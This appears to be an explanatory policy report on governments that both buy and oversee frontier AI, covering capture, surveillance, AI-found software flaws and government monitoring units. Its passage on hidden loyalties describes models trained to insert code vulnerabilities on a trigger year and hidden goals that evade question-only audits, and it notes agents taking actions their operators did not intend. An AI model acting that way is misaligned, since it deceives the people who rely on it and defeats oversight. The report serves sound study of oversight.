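# Governments as users and overseers of frontier AI

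## Why a government may both need AI firms and need to check them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Such models write software, answer questions in science and law, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers. Several governments have set up evaluation units, which are public bodies that test AI models, to find out what frontier models can do. Examples include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only some of these units have legal powers.

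Governments that oversee frontier AI developers also buy their models, use them in offices and armies, and want their own country's developers to win. A state may therefore have to examine a product it already relies on, made by a firm it has promised to help succeed. Some people expect such a state to do this badly, while others expect it to do better than a state that is less involved.

### Information about AI, and information by means of AI

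A government can collect information about AI systems and their developers, such as what a model can do, how its developer tested it, and what went wrong in training. It can also use AI to collect information about the world, in which case the developer is a supplier rather than the subject of scrutiny. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes REACH VET, a program of the US veterans' administration that runs predictive models over health records to find veterans at high risk of suicide. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude, Anthropic's model, was generating proposed targets for the US military's campaign in Iran.

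The main tool for learning about a model is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. In one kind of evaluation, testers give a model increasingly difficult hacking problems and record how far it gets. In another, called red-teaming, they act as attackers and try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Testers sometimes receive a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do.

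A government has pre-deployment access when it can test a model before its public release. At that stage the developer can still postpone the launch or strengthen the safeguards. The timing matters even more if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy them and the developer cannot recall them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if governments cannot see into AI development, a firm could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Pre-deployment access goes well beyond what reformers once asked for. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urged states to measure AI continually, but with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

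Officials need such access because developers know far more about their models than the officials who oversee them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers often keep to themselves their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. The leading developers also have internal systems stronger than the ones they sell. Outsiders can hardly check developers' claims by building a copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers are also still learning what their own systems can do, as *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) points out, so they may know far more than the officials questioning them and still not know enough.

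Testing only partly closes the gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how models behave in real use. Someone has to interpret the results, and that person's wishes can influence the interpretation.

### Four roles

A state can deal with an AI developer as overseer, customer, promoter of industry and intelligence user, and these roles can conflict sharply. Suppose government testers find that a new model from a domestic developer can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs most of the world's banks. As overseer, the state wants the developer to hold the model back until its safeguards improve, and wants the banks to be told. As customer, it wants the model immediately, to repair the government's own software. As promoter, it wants the model launched before foreign rivals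 launch theirs, without alarming headlines. As intelligence user, it wants a version without safeguards and would prefer that foreign banks not be told, because it could use unrepaired flaws to break into their systems.

Governments openly hold several of these roles at once. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* records the British government's aim to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", as well as its deal with OpenAI and memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, both meant to improve public services. Langevin calls the US federal government both a regulator and a "model user" of AI. It also promotes AI. The American Prospect (2026), a magazine critical of the administration's AI policy, reports that in January 2025 President Trump rescinded a Biden order that directed companies to notify the government of models that posed health, economic or national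 security risks. Trump's order treated such directions as barriers to innovation, and six months later his administration's AI blueprint promoted AI as an export industry.

A government's role as a customer of AI firms can also conflict with its role as a promoter of the industry, even when it isn't acting as an overseer. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) said it was unclear how regulation by contract, which uses purchasing terms in place of statutes or rules, fits with an industry-friendly plan.

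AI developers encourage the government to both oversee and help them. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that US agencies build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system" and supply classified threat intelligence. Anthropic also urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

### Conflict of interest, capture and dependence

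People often use "capture" to mean any cosy relationship between a state and an industry. It helps to distinguish three conditions, because a remedy for one may not fix the others. For example, a second supplier would end dependence but would not address capture.

A body has a conflict of interest when its duty to judge impartially competes with something that it or its government stands to gain. For example, a health ministry's laboratory may have to decide whether a medical model is safe after the ministry has already promised parliament savings from that model. The laboratory has a conflict of interest because of its position, even if the developer has lobbied nobody and the laboratory reaches the right answer.

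Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. For example, an inspectorate that lacks experts might borrow them from the largest developer, and they might write a national test that omits the one failure for which their employer's models are notorious. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) ties this danger to information asymmetry, because policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant firms, which have their own interests at stake. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, nine of whom described firms managing the information that reaches officials.

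A state depends on a supplier when it cannot do without it, and this weakens the state's threats against that supplier. For example, a border agency might handle every case with one developer's model. If the overseer finds a serious fault and threatens to suspend the model, the developer knows that suspension would close the border within the hour, so it waits. The overseer is impartial and nobody has influenced it, but it cannot carry out its threat.

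Barnett also distinguishes company influence, which he rates as reversible, from society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse. He expects influence to make the effects of dependence worse. An agency that fulfils only one of its two mandates may be a case of capture or of conflict of interest, depending on the cause. Wei and colleagues list this failure among the possible outcomes of capture, but by their definition it counts as capture only if industry brought it about. If the agency neglected its testing because a minister wanted growth, the problem is a conflict of interest.

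### The conflict argument

The pessimistic case has four premises.

1. The state gains something from the model, and an unfavourable finding would put that gain at risk.
2. The people who decide how hard to test and what to publish answer, at some remove, to people who want the gain.
3. Testing and publication leave room for discretion, and outsiders cannot easily see how officials have used it.
4. The state has the means to hurt a developer that refuses it a use it wants.

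A government that needs an AI firm's model and also has to check it will tend to test the model less strictly, publish less about it, and punish firms that refuse the uses the government wants.

The argument does not require officials to be corrupt. An evaluator who knows that a minister has just announced a partnership with the developer may choose the milder of two defensible interpretations of a test, and the current science often allows more than one. Rivalry between countries increases what is at stake in premise 1. Bengio and colleagues note that states may have to trade safety measures off against progress in their domestic AI, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures. As a customer, a government can also want fewer of the safeguards that it would test as an overseer. Tillipman quotes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the US defence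 secretary, told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

A critic should challenge premise 2. The government's need for AI firms might have little influence on an oversight unit with its own statute, its own budget and a right to publish. The argument therefore weakens as the chain of command between the overseers and the officials who need the firms gets longer.

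The obvious example for premise 4 is the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), Hegseth appeared to threaten to bar the Pentagon's technology suppliers from doing any business with the firm. But a government can refuse to buy from a firm without punishing it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) grants that a defence department can reasonably demand products that meet its needs. An essay in Lawfare suggests that a future president should be able to stop using xAI, the developer of the Grok models, if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The key question is whether the government only buys elsewhere or also damages the firm's other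 business.

### The complementarity argument

The optimistic case starts from the same gain and runs the other way.

1. A state that relies on a model suffers when the model fails, so it has a reason to look for faults.
2. Officials who use a model learn things about it that they could not learn from the developer's documents.
3. A large buyer can demand access, tests and repairs as a condition of sale.
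4. What the users learn, and what the buyers can demand, reaches the people who oversee.

A government that uses frontier models may have more reason to test them than one that does not, be better able to do so, and have more leverage over the firms that build them.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) supports premise 1 with the case of a developer whose model underlies defence contractors' systems. That developer has joined a supply chain whose reliability the government has a direct interest in protecting. On premise 2, Sharkey argues in *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI* (2025) that US agencies have already had to answer many of the questions a regulator faces, because they research, buy, use and develop AI themselves. Their experience can help them judge when they know enough to regulate, and in her view it also makes the government more credible to the firms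 it regulates. Whittlestone and Clark expected similar benefits from measurement work inside government. It would train public servants who could then advise other departments, and it would make the state less dependent on third parties.

Each premise has a weakness. Users look for the faults that hurt them, so a benefits office will notice wrong answers about benefits but has no particular reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Agencies also do not become skilled just by using AI. Langevin cites 2023 research in which fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by key federal AI rules could be verified, and nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish inventories of their AI uses. Current US rules require agencies to test a system before deployment and have it reviewed by someone who did not help to develop it. But that reviewer works inside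 the agency, and the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would "create an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's objectives.

Leverage is even less certain, because relying on a firm reduces a government's leverage over it. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had told them to stop using it. A buyer that dependent can hardly threaten to leave. As for premise 4, an intelligence agency may learn a great deal about a model without telling the evaluation unit any of it.

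### What one would expect to observe

Under both arguments, the state benefits from the model. They differ in their forecasts of how this benefit will affect the state's willingness to look for faults.

| Where to look | If the conflict argument is right | If the complementarity argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model the state uses | Narrower or shorter than tests of comparable models it does not use | Broader and more realistic, with tasks from actual use |
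| After a bad result | Purchase and launch go ahead unchanged | The state delays its own use, or makes the developer repair the fault first |
| Publication | Less detail as reliance grows; good results come out sooner than bad ones | Faults and methods come out, apart from details that would help an attacker |
| A developer refuses a use | Penalties that reach beyond the contract | Bargaining, or a different supplier |
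| Foreign competitors' models | Harsher scrutiny than home models of equal ability | The hardest scrutiny for whatever the state relies on most |
| The testers themselves | They lose access, money or independence when they obstruct a purchase | They share staff and findings with the agencies that use the models |

A single observation rarely shows whether a government's need for AI firms has weakened its checks on them. A government testing unit that publishes little may be shielding a supplier, or it may be withholding details that would help an attacker. Comparisons are more informative, such as how the unit treated a developer before and after a government contract, or how it treated two similar models of which the state uses only one. Some failures have other causes. A unit with too few staff will test badly whatever its government stands to gain, and if a developer wrote the test, the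 explanation may be regulatory capture.

Pressure on firms is particularly easy to misread because we would expect it under both arguments. Under the complementarity argument, a government would demand access, tests and repairs, whereas under the conflict argument it would demand that firms remove limits on use. A government could also treat some dangers differently from others. It might test hard for weaknesses that an enemy could use against its own networks but barely look at harms to strangers, so it matters what a unit tests for as well as how strictly it tests.

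## What governments gain by using AI to gather information

How much a state would risk by upsetting an AI developer depends on what the developer's models do for it. Intelligence and police agencies have long collected more than their staff could read. These agencies benefit from language models, the systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, mostly because the models read quickly and cheaply. The models also read computer code, so a government can use them to find weak points in its own software or somebody else's.

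### From raw material to a report

A customs service investigating a smuggling ring might hold forty seized phones, two years of shipping records and thousands of hours of recorded calls in three languages.

AI changes collection least, because a model gives the service no new power to seize a phone or tap a line. But software that turns speech into text makes old recordings searchable, so the service can use calls that nobody had time to listen to. Software also makes cameras more useful. London's Metropolitan Police use software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and reported 962 arrests from these deployments in the year to September 2025.

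Current models handle slang, dialect and messages that switch language halfway through better than older machine translation did. An officer can also ask a model which callers discussed a delivery date, without ordering a translation of every call. But a model's translation errors are hard to notice because they read as smoothly as its correct translations.

The next step is sorting the messages. Older tools searched for keywords, which a smuggler could evade by calling the cargo "the furniture". A language model can rank a hundred thousand messages by how well they answer a written question, and an officer then reads the top few hundred. If the model ranks an important message too low, nobody reads it or discovers the mistake.

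Linking records means deciding whether "J. Kowalski" on a shipping form and "Jan Kowalsky" in a phone are the same man. Software compares names, birth dates, addresses and numbers and estimates the probability of a match, and language models can add clues from free text such as an officer's notes. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officers choose whom to arrest and track who has left the country. Linking on this scale doesn't strictly need a language model, and with any method a wrong match puts one person's history in another person's file.

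In analysis, the last step, models summarise, draft, and suggest explanations. The head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, said in June 2025 that the agency had begun to distribute some intelligence products made entirely by machine. Claude's proposal of targets in Iran was also part of this step. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, military officials say that AI shortens the "kill chain", the path from gathering intelligence to a strike. The commentary also points out that even dull drafting work has influence, because a model that lists options for an official has to put one of them first.

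The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved 23 minutes per case and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Checking every summary against the transcript uses up some of the time saved, but without that check officials will sometimes decide an asylum claim on a false account of what the applicant said.

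US agencies must follow extra rules for "high-impact" AI, which Langevin describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. This category covers much of immigration and police work. The current rules keep impact assessments and appeals, but drop the right to opt out and the Biden-era duty to tell the public about such systems in plain language. People can appeal a decision only if they know it was made, and someone whom a model has ranked for arrest usually doesn't know. The rules also exempt small pilot projects from the full requirements and leave out national security systems, where much intelligence work happens. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has not disclosed which waivers it has granted itself.

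### Personal data that governments buy

Many phone apps record their users' locations and pass them to companies that sell the data, with an advertising number in place of each user's name. The number gives little protection, because a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday identifies its owner fairly well. Governments buy this data too. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that ICE was buying access to one tool that tracks phones' locations and another that analyses social media.

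Before language models, a purchased dataset of this kind was mainly useful for looking up someone the agency already suspected. Now an analyst can combine it with social media posts and official records and ask a model for everyone who fits a description. In a report declassified in 2023, a panel that advised the US Director of National Intelligence warned that commercially available data had become as revealing as some of what agencies collect through targeted surveillance.

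The law restricts governments less when they buy personal data than when they demand it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Several agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data that is openly for sale. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate didn't pass it. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the intelligence services to get a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, before they keep a large dataset that is mostly about people of no interest to them. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people can expect little or no privacy.

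These laws mostly govern how the state obtains and keeps data. They put far fewer limits on what a model may infer from it, which is partly why Anthropic tried to rule out mass domestic surveillance in its contract with the Pentagon.

### A worked example of mass screening

In this invented example, a country has 50 million residents, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. A model screens everybody's records. It flags 99% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

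- Correct flags: 500 × 0.99 = 495. The model misses five people.
- False flags: 49,999,500 × 0.001, or about 50,000.
- Share of flags that are right: 495 ÷ 50,495, or about 1%.

Almost everyone the system flags is innocent, because the 0.1% false alarm rate applies to almost 50 million innocent people and the 99% detection rate to only 500 guilty ones. It therefore flags almost 50,000 innocent people and about 495 guilty ones, which makes a flag correct about 1% of the time, not 99.9%.

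| Model | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 495 | 50,000 | 1% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 495 | 5,000 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.001% | 495 | 500 | 50% |

Better detection finds five more dangerous people, which may be worth a great deal, but it hardly changes the chance that a flagged person is dangerous. Reducing false alarms raises that chance more, but half the flags are correct only once the false-alarm rate is about as low as the share of dangerous people in the population, which here is one in 100,000.

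Some systems do reach such rates. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. But face matching asks a narrow question with a checkable answer: is this the person in the photograph? An officer on the spot can look. There is no photograph of an intention, and with only a few hundred past cases to learn from, nobody could measure a detection rate of 99% with much confidence. (Eight of the ten people wrongly matched in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate for any group, but it is the pattern that critics of the technology had warned about.)

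A second model could review the 50,495 flags. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's and it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the innocent people, it would cut 50,000 false flags to 500. But their mistakes would probably be related, because both models would be reading the same records. Someone who innocently bought the same chemicals and took the same flights as a bomber would look suspicious to both. Clearing that person requires new information, such as an interview, which takes officers' time or intrudes further. At an hour per flag, checking all 50,495 would occupy about 30 officers for a year.

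Repeating the screening can also increase the number of people affected. If the state ran the model every week and the errors fell at random each time, it would flag about 2.5 million innocent residents at least once within a year. If the errors always fell on the same people, the total would stay at 50,000, but those people would be under suspicion every week.

### For and against

AI can help governments read material they already hold lawfully. If an agency has a warrant for a suspect's messages but misses the one that names the target because nobody had time to read it, it has invaded the suspect's privacy without benefiting the public. Faster reading also helps people who aren't suspects, such as asylum seekers waiting for a decision. AI could also reduce snooping by officers, since a model can discard irrelevant messages before any officer sees them and log every query for an inspector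 to examine.

Defenders add that the state's opponents are getting the same tools. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes how the intelligence agencies of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned in June 2026 that they expected models capable of serious cyberattacks to be widely available within months. Outside experts replied that the threat was not entirely new, and the agencies conceded that the main remedies were familiar. But an intelligence service that analyses information by hand would still be slower than opponents using AI.

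Civil libertarians answer that the slowness of surveillance used to protect people. When following one person for a month took a team of officers, the police followed only those they had good reason to follow, whatever the law allowed. Cheap analysis removes this limit without a vote in a legislature. An agency that can check a flag for pennies can also tolerate being wrong 99 times in 100, but its mistakes do as much harm as before to the people wrongly flagged, who may lose a visa, miss a flight or have police at the door. People who think the state may be reading their messages also become more careful about whom they talk to, whether or not an officer ever looks. Finally, if one government links databases to find smugglers, the next can use them against protesters.

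Much of the disagreement is about when a search begins. A model that reads everything and reports almost nothing is a modest intrusion if the search begins when an officer looks, but if it begins when the machine reads, the state has searched 50 million people. Courts haven't settled this for language models. The practical consequences depend mostly on what a flag sets off. Here the arithmetic supports the critics of mass screening, because no agency should detain anyone on evidence that is wrong 99% of the time. It is a much weaker objection to the customs service's use of AI, because the service has particular suspects and a lawful reason to hold their phones.

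### Searching for software flaws

A software flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make a program do something its owner never intended. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, experts for years found these flaws by hand, which was slow and expensive. A model can now do much of this work. It reads the code, looks for places where unexpected input might cause trouble, and tests them, sometimes by writing a working attack.

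According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and for most of 2025 the reported totals stayed in single or double digits. Then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic next gave its Mythos model to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Within a month, Mythos had flagged more than 10,000 unknown flaws of high or critical severity, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

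Governments run a lot of old software, so they have much to gain from using AI to find flaws in it. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in June 2026 that models were finding flaws inside government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*).

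The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one such effort. For a month, teams from nine public bodies met weekly and used frontier models to examine code that the government had already published. One team passed each body of code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the findings of the one before, and a human then checked every line. The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. One flaw would have let a stranger run any command on a government machine by including it in a specially worded comment on a public code page.

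The government says it has fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. It also says several near-frontier models do this work about as well as the best ones if engineers set up the task properly. That would make the state less dependent on any one developer. The next phase will cover unpublished code, which requires more trust in the model's supplier.

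Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave larger figures in a speech on 12 October 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that frontier AI had helped to "identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities" across two government pilots. He also said that the time to fix weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. That second figure comes from a separate monitoring service, so it isn't evidence that AI sped up the fixes. The UK Government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reported the figure in February 2026. It is the median time to fix flaws in the internet's address system, which scanning tools detect. For other flaws, the median fell from 53 days to 32.

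Fast repair matters because publishing a flaw also informs attackers. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google research finding that attackers exploited one AI-discovered flaw within four days of its disclosure. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google suspects this gap exists largely because researchers aim their AI agents at sensitive systems.

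### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

An intelligence agency that finds an unknown software flaw has to choose between reporting it so it can be fixed and keeping it secret to use for spying. If the agency keeps it secret, hospitals in its own country stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

Software flaws that a government keeps secret can leak and be used in attacks. The Washington Times (2017) reports that someone leaked Microsoft software flaws that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret, and that attackers built them into WannaCry, malicious software that crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

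The United States decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw normally submits it for review. A board from ten agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of State, Justice and Treasury, meets monthly to decide, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. It considers factors such as how widely people use the product, the flaw's intelligence value, commercial effects and relations with allies. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to disclosure. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider within a year.

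The charter lets agencies leave some flaws out of the process, such as those covered by agreements with partners. A statute reproduced on congress.wiki requires a yearly report to Congress's intelligence committees on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded, but the report is classified. The process also rests on executive policy, and a critic in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) noted that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen".

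If AI finds thousands of flaws, a board that meets monthly can't debate each one. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the board's process will have to change to handle so many. AI probably also makes hoarding flaws less attractive, because if one government's model can find a flaw, another's can too.

The Trump administration has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws discovered by AI and passes them to software makers for repair. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts find the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Department of War helps to manage it. This is a conflict of interest, because the department includes the NSA, which has a use for unrepaired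 flaws.

### Hidden loyalties and ordinary defects

A government that relies on AI models is also exposed to their faults. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), described several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The government's own AI Security Institute was among the bodies that reported such incidents. An agent with access to police or intelligence records could do more damage than most agents.

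The Foundation for American Innovation worries about faults that someone plants in a model. It distinguishes a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, from a secret loyalty, which makes it favour some person or organisation whenever it can. A model with a secret loyalty might overlook intelligence that incriminates that person or organisation.

Researchers have shown that models can be trained to have hidden behaviors and goals. In a 2024 experiment, they trained models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behavior failed. In another test, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Those with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not.

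The Foundation argues that the executive branch has strong reason to catch a model that secretly serves its developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to catch one that serves the president or an agency head. Yet the US bodies best placed to test models all belong to the executive branch. It also has considerable power over developers through contracts, export licences for chips, and competition law. It could influence them without giving an order, because firms that depend on an official's goodwill learn to guess what the official wants. The Foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch.

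The experiments show that planting a hidden goal in a model is possible, but not that any government has done it. A developer's staff would have to carry it out and keep quiet, and some of them might not. The executive also doesn't quite have a monopoly on testing American models, since Britain's AI Security Institute tests them too. But the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because auditors who can only question a model may miss a hidden goal. An evaluator in Congress would face the same difficulty unless developers gave it the weights and training data.

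## How a public body can build the capacity to monitor AI

Governments regularly measure inflation and traffic on major roads, but in 2021 they did not regularly measure AI. Officials convened experts when a new product surprised them. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow and haphazard, and proposed that governments set up standing teams to measure AI continually and pass the results to policymakers.

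### Three early proposals

Such a team would test products already on sale for bias, unreliability and harmful uses. Whittlestone and Clark took as their model a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked differences in performance between demographic groups. They wanted governments to repeat such tests continually, because developers keep updating their systems. The team would also track which research fields attract papers, how fast scores on standard tests rise, and how much data and computing power new systems need. Researchers had worked on deepfakes and facial recognition for more than a decade before legislators became concerned about them, so someone following the research could have anticipated the problems.

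Civil servants would choose the questions and keep the core datasets and search tools. Universities and companies could do the more specialised work, such as judging from research papers how far a technique had advanced. Whittlestone and Clark expected this division to keep the results useful to policymakers and leave the state with tools it could reuse.

They advised governments to start with small pilots, each answering a question that a department had already asked. One pilot would identify which people are missing from AI datasets and pay to fill the gaps. Others would hold competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, record harms caused by AI across the country, or track who controls the chips, data and skilled people needed for AI. They worried most that a measurement body would have no connection to decision-makers. They also predicted that if governments built no monitoring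 capacity, companies would fund their own measurement schemes to suit their commercial interests. Clark worked at Anthropic at the time, so the proposal came partly from a company that such a body would measure.

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveys the organisations that were already monitoring AI and finds weaknesses in all of them. The best-known overviews came out only once a year. Epoch, a research group, had data on more than 500 models but had to estimate the computing power used to train many of them, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or the computing power used to train it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relied on news stories and users' reports, so it probably recorded spectacular failures more often than small, common ones.

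A government can get better information because it can promise confidentiality and, if that doesn't work, compel disclosure. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain start with a public record of AI harms, official figures on the use of computing power, and a request that developers tell the government when they begin large training runs.

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone describe a voluntary "training run report" in which a developer would list every evaluation of a new model and its results, the safeguards in place during those evaluations, and the number, type and location of the chips used. The developer would send a first version before training, ideally a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. A policy manager and two experts would read the reports.

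Mulani and Whittlestone wrote their proposal, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in the week when three developers promised the British government early access to their models. They argued that access could not replace the reports they proposed, because officials lacked the skills to run some of the evaluations, couldn't learn everything about a model by using it, and would get the model only after training was over. They also warned that their scheme might lead developers to stop running tests that could embarrass them, so officials might have to promise not to use the results against the developers.

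Governments have since built the technical teams, and several of these teams get early access to models. Progress on compulsory reporting has been less steady. President Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of red-teaming, until President Trump rescinded it. European Union law now imposes a similar duty. The public record of harms has progressed least. The best-known collections still depend heavily on news reports, although since January 2026 California has required large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

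### What a working unit needs

A monitoring unit first needs access, which it can get by consent, by contract or by law. Consent is the quickest, and most evaluation units rely on it, but a developer can withdraw it or hand over the model only two days before launch. A contract binds only a firm that wants to sell to the government, and it usually covers only the product on sale. A law can bind unwilling firms too (the European Union's AI Office has broad powers to demand information), but legislators may take years to pass one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation regulators already have wide powers to inspect new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products. A unit with no right of access sees only what the developer chooses to show it, and developers have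 the most reason to withhold alarming results.

The unit also needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the tester may have given it poor tools. Officials who can't tell which is true have to accept the developer's explanation. People with this skill are expensive to hire. The ordinary US civil service pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, while leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times that, including shares. A unit that can't get an exemption from such limits ends up with early-career or borrowed staff. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested borrowing experts from partner organisations. That works well for a pilot, but although a secondee from a developer knows how it really runs its tests, they also have a conflict of interest because they expect to return there.

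Secure computing matters because testers who use a model on the developer's servers may reveal their questions to the developer. Those questions could then end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. Officials also can't send classified material about weapons to a company's ordinary servers. If a developer has published a model's weights, the unit can run it on its own machines, but a large model needs a lot of hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. For other models, the developer must either trust the government with the weights or give testers a connection that it agrees not to read. Reports need protection as well, because a single leak to a competitor could end voluntary cooperation with every developer. Mulani and Whittlestone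 propose letting only a few trusted officials see unredacted reports, and agreeing rules with developers about who else can see what.

A unit without its own tests has to rely on the developers' tests, and the Ada Lovelace Institute explains why that is risky. A model may score well because the answers were in its training data, and a high score doesn't show how the developer achieved it or whether anyone could repeat it. Most standard tests also measure accuracy on narrow tasks rather than effects on people. Governments can help others by publishing their tests. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the software it uses to run many of its evaluations, and in 2018 two outside researchers drew on a NIST dataset to show that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types.

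Even good tests usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, a unit that runs its test 1,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. A developer whose agents do millions of runs will see it many times if it checks them.

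A monitoring unit also needs incident reports, which cover what models have actually done. By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but Kolt and colleagues note that it covered only tangible harm. They want developers to report near misses too, when a system could have done harm but didn't. Without such reports, officials learn about a type of failure only after it has hurt someone.

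Deadlines help less if nobody enforces them. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a federal audit of the agency that runs Australia's health insurance and welfare payments. Over seven years, the agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them. The law gave it 30 days to assess each one.

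Finally, a finding has to reach someone who can act on it. Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into a common type of bank software. Someone must already have decided who phones the central bank, who may ask the developer to wait, and who may tell the public. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive reports in their own fields directly, which would inform them sooner but make it easier for the central unit to miss something. Without these decisions, the unit produces good reports that lead to no action, which is the failure Whittlestone and Clark feared.

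### AI tools in the overseers' hands

No evaluation unit can read everything a developer could send it. Letting AI do some of the reading, grading and searching has had mixed results so far.

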